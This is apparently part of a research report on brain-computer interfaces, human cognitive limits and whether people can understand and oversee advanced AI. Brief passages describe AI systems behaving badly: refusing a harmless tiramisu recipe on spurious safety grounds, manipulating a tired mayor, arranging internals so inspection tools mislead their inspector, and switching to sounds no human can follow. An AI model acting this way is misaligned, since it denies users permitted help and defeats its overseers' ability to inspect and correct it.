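Most of the evidence about mood and personality comes from deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes far below the brain's surface deliver constant electrical pulses. Well over 100,000 people have had the treatment, mostly for Parkinson's disease, and it often greatly improves their movement. The current can also alter their mood and personality, though nobody intends it to.

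In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues reported on a 65-year-old woman with no history of depression. When they sent current through one electrode contact, she began to cry within seconds and said that she no longer wanted to live. The feeling went away less than 90 seconds after they switched the current off.

Leentjens and colleagues described a harder case in 2004. Stimulation let a 62-year-old Dutch man move again but also made him manic, and medication did not control the mania. With the stimulator off, he was clear-headed but confined to bed. His doctors asked him to choose in that state, and he chose stimulation, which meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

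Single cases cannot show how common such effects are. In a survey of 55 treatment centres, Voon and colleagues (2008) found that 24 of 5,311 Parkinson's patients had died by suicide after surgery for brain stimulation, and another 48 had attempted it. The suicide rate in the first year after surgery was higher than expected in the general population. Stimulation may not be the cause, since patients also change their medication after surgery and some are disappointed with their lives.

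For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease: a distressed mind in a repaired body?* (2006), Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients who had brain surgery for Parkinson's disease. Nineteen said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation, even though they moved better. Of the 24 who had partners, 17 had conflicts in the relationship. The study had no comparison group, so some of these problems may come from recovering suddenly after years of illness. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued in 2021 that ethicists had built a large literature about personality change on thin evidence.

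These reports show that stimulation can change what a person feels and wants, sometimes within seconds, but not that anyone can use it to change a particular belief or loyalty. Like the Parkinson's study that Bostrom cited, they are also weak evidence about healthy people with devices in the brain's outer layer.

A device that only reads avoids these effects and gives an untrusted AI no direct way to influence the brain. It still carries other risks, and *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* (2026) lists data breaches and surveillance among them. An AI that could see when the mayor was tired or anxious could choose that moment to put the contract on her screen. niplav points out that an AI might even manipulate someone inspecting it, by arranging its internal workings so that the inspection tools showed something misleading. This would not require an implant. A read-only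 device is still much safer for oversight, but it could not give people the understanding that Sutskever wants them to receive.

### Who gets enhanced, and who can refuse

If implants that improved thinking were expensive, wealthy people could use them to earn more and then buy better ones. Gordon and Seth fear that this could divide society permanently. Prices might fall, as they did for mobile phones, but by then the first users could be far ahead. An enhanced minority would also be hard for anyone else to supervise, which would create the same problem that people face in overseeing AI.

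Cheap implants could cause the opposite problem. People might adopt them to avoid falling behind at work and then learn to think in whatever way the device handled best. Gordon and Seth call this possible result a "mental monoculture". They cite evidence that groups whose members think differently solve problems better, so inspectors with identical implants might work faster than today's inspectors but all miss the same mistake.

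### What the law covers

The broadest rules come from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In November 2025 its 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that includes freedom of thought, meaning that people keep control over their own minds. Smedley (2025) notes that it also covers monitoring at work, the protection of children and products designed to influence behaviour. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it calls for guidance on which kinds of enhancement are acceptable and which should be off limits. The Recommendation therefore addresses outside influence, unequal access and pressure to adopt, but it cannot restrain a dictatorship, because governments are free to ignore it.

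American states have concentrated on regulating neural data. Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act*, a law firm's analysis, lists California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana as states that have acted on its collection, use and disclosure. California's law covers measurements of the whole nervous system, Connecticut's covers only the brain and spinal cord, and Colorado's applies to data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. These laws could limit how a company exploits recordings from a headset. But they mainly bind businesses, so they offer little protection against a government, and they do not regulate what a device sends into the brain.

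The federal *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, which three senators introduced in September 2025, would go further. Its definition of neurotechnology includes devices that stimulate or alter the nervous system. The bill would require the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, to study manipulation as well as privacy, and to recommend which uses to forbid even when the person consents.

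The bill would also stop federal agencies from using neurotechnology in ways that broke official guidance. It is the only one of these American measures aimed at the government's own conduct. The prohibition could take about two years and eight months to begin, because the deadlines allow a year for the study, 180 days for guidance, 60 days to make the guidance binding and another year before the prohibition starts. The bill would not directly bind private companies. That would require a further law.

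Chile has gone furthest, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a consumer headset. The amendment binds the state, and because it covers brain activity as well as data, it could in principle apply to harmful brain stimulation. But the Emotiv case tested only the part about data, and a dictator who controlled the courts could disregard the whole amendment.

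None of these rules deals with recipes for ruin, because they govern what happens to a person's brain, not what she discovers with it. Bostrom's suggestions come closer. They include background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and having a small number of closely watched companies make DNA to order. Those measures would apply equally to enhanced people, ordinary people and anyone using an AI.

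Anna Wexler, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies consumer brain devices, thinks alarm about thought-reading is premature. In *Separating neuroethics from neurohype* (2019) she criticised ethicists for treating speculative abilities as imminent when the headsets on sale had none of them. Decoders have improved a great deal since then, but the best still need a willing user and either an implant or a hospital scanner. Her objection applies much less to writing to the brain, because stimulators have been changing some patients' moods since the 1990s.

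## Are there ideas that people cannot grasp with the brains they have?

Sutskever's case for a merge fails if a good enough tutor could teach people whatever an AI knows. Philosophers argued about the limits of human understanding long before AI existed. Chess and mathematics now provide some evidence, because experts have tried to learn from AI that plays better than the best humans and has proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

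### Mysteries and universal explainers

The linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which people have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which may be beyond the human mind. He compared people with rats, which can learn to run complicated mazes but never one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they cannot form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky argued that human brains have limits too, because the built-in structure that makes people good at science must also close off other ways of thinking, much as the genes that let an embryo grow arms prevent it from growing wings.

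The philosopher Colin McGinn called this "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a property if it has no way to form a concept of it, though the property may be real and another kind of mind may grasp it easily. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. In his view, looking inward can't show people how their experiences are linked to brain cells, because they find only the experiences. Examining a brain reveals only the cells, and any theory people build to explain what they see there will be about more things of the same physical sort, so it won't explain the link either.

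Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, thought the comparison with animals was misleading. A monkey that cannot understand electrons cannot understand questions about electrons either, so those questions never puzzle it. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, and language lets them keep combining words into new questions and answers. This difference weakens the analogy, but people may still be unable to understand the answers to some questions they can ask.

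The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure altogether. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. His argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a single simple machine can carry out the computations of every other machine of its kind, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same instructions, so they could in principle work through anything an AI computes. If the AI's only advantages are speed and memory, people can make up the difference with notes and computers of their own. Deutsch thinks that claiming part of nature can be explained, but never by people, amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

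However, a person can work through a computation without understanding it. John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without knowing any of the language. Someone who spent many years calculating a chess program's next move by hand would get the move but not know why it was good.

Deutsch would agree that this is not understanding. He thinks understanding means creating an explanation, and that the ability to create explanations has a threshold, as computation does. A mind that has passed the threshold can gain only speed and memory. He and McGinn disagree mainly about this threshold. There is good reason to believe in one for computation, because every realistic computer design proposed so far computes only what Turing's machine can, but nobody has a comparable result for explanation.

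Even if McGinn is right that people cannot understand how brains produce consciousness, the mayor does not need to understand that to check a water contract. Cognitive closure would threaten oversight only if it also applied to the ideas behind an AI's decisions.

### Too strange, too large or too slow

Deutsch's claim assumes enough time and memory, but a human supervisor is short of both. In practice, a person could be unable to grasp an idea for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

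There might be ideas that no human mind can form. The best-known candidate is McGinn's link between the brain and consciousness. It will probably remain only a candidate, because anyone who could state such an idea clearly enough to confirm it would already have grasped most of it. More time and paper would not help, because the brain itself would have to change. The later section on writing concepts into the brain considers whether an implant could change it enough.

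An idea might also be too large to hold in mind at once. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing all possible maps to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked. A mathematician can understand how the computer checked any one case, but nobody can hold all of them in mind and see why four colours are enough. Many mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying for that reason.

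Finally, an idea might take longer to learn than anyone lives. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day, without a day off, would need

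17,400,000 ÷ 480 ≈ 36,000 days, or about 99 years.

These last two limits can change. A better explanation may be shorter, and a diagram can help people see a large idea as a whole. People can also divide the work. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* compares the proof to the software of a Boeing 787, which is only about a third as long. No single engineer knows all of that software either, but a company's engineers can maintain it together. Such shared knowledge would not satisfy Sutskever, who wants each person to understand what their own AI is doing.

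### Giving people new things to think with

Michael Nielsen, who fears that enhancement would lead people to recipes for ruin sooner, has long been interested in extending human thought without touching the brain. Nielsen (2016) describes words, maps and computer interfaces as "cognitive technologies", which people invent, absorb, and then think with. One of his examples is Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground. The earlier map had become too complicated for passengers to follow, so Beck gave up accurate geography and showed only which stations connect to which. People who learn to read his map can plan a route in a way that would not have occurred to them before.

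Nielsen also thinks that some ideas seem harder than they are because experts do not share how they really think. When the mathematician William Thurston mentioned this to a colleague, Andrew Gleason, Gleason said that while teaching a certain topic in algebra he pictured the objects moving into circular formations, like dancers, but would never tell his students so. As a student, Thurston had spent a long time trying to attach a meaning to the same objects, without a picture that his teachers may well have had.

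Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, suggest that AI could be a source of new pictures and operations of this kind. They show how with a tool for designing fonts:

1. A letter drawn on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learns to rebuild it from only 40.
2. The user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The tool averages the 40 numbers for each group and subtracts one average from the other.
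3. The result is a recipe for boldness. Adding a little of it to the numbers for any font makes that font bolder.

When the network makes a capital A bolder, it moves the crossbar down to keep the hole at the top open, as professional designers do to make the letter easier to read. A simple program would thicken every line and soon fill the hole. The network learned this rule from examples, and a beginner who plays with the tool can see it applied and may start to use it.

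Carter and Nielsen contrast this with "outsourcing", where a person hands a question to a computer and gets an answer back, as the mayor does when she reads her AI's reports. They offer their approach as an alternative both to leaving people as they are and to modifying them with neural interfaces. They also warn that a good new way of thinking may seem baffling at first. Richard Feynman's diagrams of colliding particles mystified other physicists when he presented them in 1948, but the diagrams proved more powerful than the algebra his audience had preferred.

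The font tool is weak evidence that people could learn what an advanced AI knows. Its network learned from fonts designed by people, so its rules were already human rules. Carter and Nielsen did not test whether users learned those rules, and they admit that the tool leaves users to discover them for themselves. Users can also learn a model's mistakes this way. In one model of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures.

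### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

A better test would start from an AI that had taught itself and was stronger than any human. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero's network still encoded many of the concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players do not use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

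Schut and colleagues first checked whether there was anything new to find. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed it thousands of positions from its own games and thousands from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent ways the activations varied in each set. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. This is a rough measure, but it suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something that the grandmasters' play doesn't.

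To find individual concepts, they chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. In each position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen continuation, *z*⁺, with those along a worse one, *z*⁻, and asked a computer for a set of weights *v* such that

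*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step of the continuation.

The weights identify something that is consistently more present in the good plan than in the bad one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many sets of weights would satisfy the condition, so the computer searched for one that used as few activations as possible. Each resulting set counted as a candidate concept.

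Most candidates were useless, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

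All four grandmasters had won world titles of some kind. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

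| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, tempting the opponent to push a pawn at it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had picked. This seemingly pointless detour gets the pawn to move, which weakens the opposing king and lets White later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's move, the same sacrifice loses. Players know each part of this plan from other games, but the combination goes against what they have learned about protecting valuable pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

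The results are encouraging but uncertain. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but a much more likely one than the published figure suggests.

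A bigger weakness is that no grandmaster practised on other material for comparison. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may have just prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players are less likely to be affected. They ruled out the same explanation for the AI student by also training it on random positions, and could have done so for the grandmasters by giving each of them some random positions from AlphaZero's games.

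The researchers described some of the concepts the grandmasters learned, but warned that their descriptions might not fully capture them. They also said it was not obvious what two puzzles for the same concept had in common. By the working test of understanding, the grandmasters could apply an idea to a new case, but the researchers did not test whether they could explain it or notice when AlphaZero had applied it wrongly, as a supervisor would need to.

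Evidence from Go covers far more people. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. They had no implants, only the programs and the programs' games to study. However, the researchers used a Go program to rate the moves, so some of the improvement may come from players copying the programs' moves without understanding why those moves were good.

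### New words for machine concepts

Go players may imitate a machine's move without understanding the idea behind it. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished commentators with move 37 of the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Players have studied the move ever since, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody yet understands the general idea behind it, and they argue that people need new words for such ideas.

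They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Researchers who look inside an AI for something they already have a word for are likely to find it, and then assume it matches the human idea. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a part of a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded everyone that the machine's version might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

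A single word also makes an idea easier to use. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would find it hard to form the idea of a houseboat. Chess players rely on words like "fork" and "pin" in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it might be possible to describe any machine concept in ordinary language, at length. If so, these concepts are not closed to people in McGinn's sense. New words would help mainly with ideas that are too large to hold in mind as a page of description, because a single word is easier to hold.

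The researchers tried the method on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. They added an invented word and adjusted only that word's numbers until prompts containing it produced the kind of answer they wanted. The rest of the model stayed the same, so Gemma behaved as before whenever the new word was absent.

One invented word meant roughly "really keep to this length". On the prompts tested, Gemma never produced an answer of the requested length without the word, but it often did when the instruction included it. Another word was an instruction to vary the answers. When Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. Random guessing has a 69% chance after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

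Both of these words taught the model a human idea, but oversight requires people to learn the model's ideas. For that, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to stand for whatever Gemma rated as a good answer. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe, on the grounds that dangerous ingredients could cause harm. Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. A reader can learn from this that Gemma gives its own refusals lower ratings. The experiment shows that a model can use a new word, but the researchers did not test whether people who used the word could predict Gemma's ratings, so it is still unclear whether a person can learn one.

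Later in 2025, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the invented words in plain English. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Many explanations passed, but some of them didn't help people understand the word, because they contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that had the same effect on the model as the invented one but no connection to it that a human reader would see.

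### What mathematicians have understood so far

Mathematics is the hardest test yet, because AI produced many important proofs in 2026 and mathematicians have high standards for what counts as understanding a proof.

In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and his colleague Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about formulas that combine many yes-or-no inputs into a number between 0 and 1. They proposed that if such a formula is fairly simple and its value is not almost constant, at least one input must noticeably affect the result. They showed that the conjecture, if true, would rule out one kind of advantage for quantum computers. Some researchers built their whole research programmes around it but could prove only special cases. In the autumn of 2026 David Turturean, of the start-up Physical Superintelligence, found a full proof using the company's research system and an unreleased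 Anthropic model.

People understood the proof quickly. Aaronson heard about it several weeks before its announcement in early November, and by 7 November four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written a guide to it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into four main steps and connects each one to earlier work in the field. The researchers prove a slightly weaker result than the original to make the main ideas clearer, which required understanding the proof well enough to know which parts they could simplify and what they would lose by doing so. They also had help from Anthropic's public models, an early example of AI tutoring people through an ordinary screen.

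When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof, and he joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Even when an idea is within human reach, only a few people may be able to follow it at first.

An internal Anthropic model found faster methods for two standard computing problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Many researchers had assumed that no substantially faster methods existed, and had built other results on that assumption. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams went beyond explaining the model's proof. They simplified it and strengthened its result, which shows by almost any standard that they understood it.

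AI proofs can also be much longer than the ideas in them, so page count is a poor measure of how hard those ideas are to grasp. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarised the argument in half a page. The summary presumably relies on a great deal that specialists already know, so it would not help a non-specialist like the mayor.

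This matters for the full Riemann hypothesis, because people outside Anthropic have been able to read the proof only as code. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge released the code with a four-page note and no paper. The day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics confirmed that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker is a conventional program that applies fixed logical rules, not an AI approving another AI's work. Programmers have written several independent versions of the checker, which are unlikely to share the same bug.

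Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. Like the engineer whose AI correctly warned her about the swaying footbridge, they can rely on the result but cannot yet apply the ideas behind it to other problems.

This could still change, because much of the difficulty comes from how the proof is written. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called that figure a joke and admitted that most of the material was probably unnecessary. Landymore puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. The proof also lacks what the mathematician Terence Tao calls a "penumbra", the knowledge that surrounds a proof. According to Superinteressante, a human author spends months learning which approaches fail and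 which steps matter, and some of that knowledge comes through in the writing. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the main ideas, because they move "only at biological speeds".

In the meantime, more proofs keep arriving. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 separate results, most of them from a single prompt. Suppose each result needed what the Aaronson–Ambainis proof got, a team of four experts, and that the team took a month. The whole set would take

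377 × 4 = 1,508 months of expert work, or about 126 years.

A thousand suitable mathematicians could do that in about six weeks if they dropped everything else, but they could not do it every week. Aaronson wrote that the endless supply of solutions made him tired, and he wondered whether there would ever be time to digest them. The later question about control includes whether the people who supervise AI can keep up any better.

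The evidence from mathematics is therefore mostly about how much time people have to understand proofs. When a few experts concentrated on one proof, they understood it within weeks, but nobody can give that much attention to everything AI produces. The Riemann proof may also be too large to hold in mind, but nobody will know until someone has tried to shorten it. None of these cases is evidence of an idea that people cannot form. A proof written in Lean consists of steps so small that a person could check any one of them, as Deutsch would expect, though someone could follow every step without seeing why the theorem is true.

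However, these proofs are a limited guide to what a superintelligence might think. People posed the questions, and the models learned their mathematics from human writing, so it is not surprising that human experts could follow the answers. AlphaZero is a better guide because it worked out its ideas alone. But people invented chess, and Schut and colleagues selected concepts they had reason to think were teachable.

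### What evidence of a closed idea would look like

Failing to learn something quickly does not show that it is beyond human understanding. Feynman's diagrams baffled physicists who later taught them to students. More convincing evidence would be an idea that one AI could teach to another AI of a different design, but that capable people could not learn even with years of study, good notes and the best available tutor. Those same people would also have to learn other, equally long material from the same field. Otherwise, the idea might just be too large or too slow to learn.

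Nobody has run such a test, but the chess study suggests where to start. An AI student learned all 13 of the study's concepts from examples, while the grandmasters made no progress on five. With only four puzzles before and four after, bad luck could easily explain their lack of progress. Researchers could give the same five concepts to other grandmasters, with hundreds of puzzles and several months of study. If those players improved, the concepts would only have required more practice. If they still made no progress but learned AlphaZero's other concepts without trouble, McGinn's side would have its first measured example.

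## Is the speed of the connection what limits human thought?

So far, lack of time has kept people from understanding AI's ideas more than any proven limit of the mind has. Elon Musk blames slow connections. Explaining the purpose of Neuralink in 2018, he said, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." On 30 October 2026 he predicted that within a few years Neuralink's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" (El Español, *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*, 2026). In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, Pugnet (2026) calls this "the bandwidth problem", in which AI keeps getting more capable while people still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks.

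Machines do not share the problem. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a demonstration from early 2025 in which two AI voice agents were talking in English. Once each had confirmed the other was an AI, they switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

Musk's argument depends on people thinking faster than they can type or talk. Otherwise, a faster connection would not let more of their thoughts out, and it would be idle most of the time.

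### How to count the bits in behaviour

Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection carries per second, measured in bits. To apply it to behaviour, researchers ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. In typing, hitting a key a little harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. Someone who could plausibly type any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second is producing about 10 bits a second, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Markus Meister of Caltech described this rate to The Transmitter as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second.

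In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that people's reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains. Each doubling of the options adds one bit of information and about the same extra delay, so it makes sense to speak of the rate at which people process information.

English text carries less information than the number of keys on a keyboard suggests, because readers can often guess the next letter. On average a character carries only about one bit. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, at six characters a word including the space, therefore takes in

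240 × 6 × 1 ÷ 60 = 24 bits a second.

Adults read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025). The eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. Researchers estimated this by recording from guinea pig eyes and scaling up to the million or so nerve fibres that leave a human eye. The eye's rate is about 400,000 times the roughly 25 bits a second that a reader takes from the page.

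The results depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) notes that speech carries about 39 bits a second if they count sounds but only about 13 if they count words. Twofold or threefold differences between activities therefore mean little, but no counting method would close a 400,000-fold gap.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) gathered measurements made over most of a century and concluded that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second.

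| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a top rank | 7 |
| Typing from a manuscript at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (2018 record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
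| Speaking, counted by sounds | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The last three rows are three to five times the headline figure of 10 bits a second, so that figure is a rough order of magnitude. Other estimates are lower. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated 3 to 4 bits a second for the mental control that selects what to attend to, in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*.

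The Rubik's cube bears most directly on Musk's claim, because competitors take in the information before they act on it. They study the cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the studying took about 5.5. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 a second. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the main limit, the studying should take far less time than the turning. Studying a cube includes planning and memorising as well as seeing, but those are the kinds of thinking that Musk hopes to free from the limits of slow fingers.

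Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, so the speed of individual neurons does not explain the limit. They think much of the explanation is that the brain handles sights and sounds in parallel but thinks about one thing at a time. At a party people can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible lines of play one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that thought may have inherited this restriction from the earliest nervous systems, which steered simple animals towards food. An animal can move in only one direction at a time. They do not know how the brain's wiring would impose the restriction on thought.

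"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people's inner life is much richer than anything they can express in real time. A person could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though all of them are there at once. The paper predicts that with a Neuralink implant, Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, which he could do by telephone. It adds that most paralysed people can hear and speak, so voice commands would serve them without surgery. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may overcome the limit, though he added that nobody really knows why it exists.

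### What the count leaves out

Xie and Alanwar summarise a published objection by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. The limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection is therefore encouraging for the design of robotic legs, but not for supervising an AI, which is a conscious task.

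Zheng and Meister consider whether the brain might also learn a great deal from its surroundings unconsciously. They use the example of experiments in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, so they learned log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other general features of what an animal sees, such as the range of colours and how fine the detail is, would also add only a few bits each. They accept that unconscious learning could in principle escape the limit, but they know of no convincing account of how.

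Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes implants and so has an interest in the answer, makes a different case for high bandwidth. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates the information needed to describe a person's posture. With 14 main joints, ten positions for each and ten readings a second, it comes to

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second.

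Joints move together and people do not choose each position, so this number does not refute Zheng and Meister. Angle's point about experience is better. He imagines a player who throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw expresses one bit, but the player also sees the picture, feels the ball and corrects his aim. If a computer announced "It's a cat" and threw for him, he would lose what made the game worth playing. Someone who has lost their sight may likewise want to see their children's faces, however few bits they would use.

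There could also be a faster stream of thought that existing tests miss. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that the measurements all come from people acting through an ordinary body, so they don't rule this out. The cube is evidence against it, but only for one unusual skill. A direct test would compare how fast people compose new sentences aloud and through a device that decodes silent speech. If they were much faster with the device, that would be evidence for Musk's claim.

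Bits also measure how many options a choice rules out, not how good the choice is. A novice and a grandmaster who each pick one of 32 legal chess moves both produce at most 5 bits. The mayor whose AI has negotiated a water contract produces one bit when she signs or refuses, whether or not she understands it. The limit of 10 bits a second therefore does not cap how much people can understand. As Jiang notes, a few words can convey a great deal to someone who already shares the background, so learning can let people convey more with the same number of bits.

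### What implants achieve

In a typical cursor test, one square in a grid lights up and the person clicks on it. Each correct choice among 32 squares conveys about 5 bits, so two correct clicks a second would convey 10 bits a second. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (2017) reported averages of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second for three people. Neuralink's figures are much higher, but the company reported them itself. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), one participant passed 10 bits a second in his first week, while Neuralink says healthy people using a mouse reach 8 to 10.

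Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for a mouse and less than 0.5 for a device worn on the head. Devices that need no surgery are still much slower than a mouse, but the best implants may now match it.

People can also type by trying to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a BrainGate study in which the faster of two participants reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The New York Times reports that healthy people average 51 words a minute and a few pass 120.

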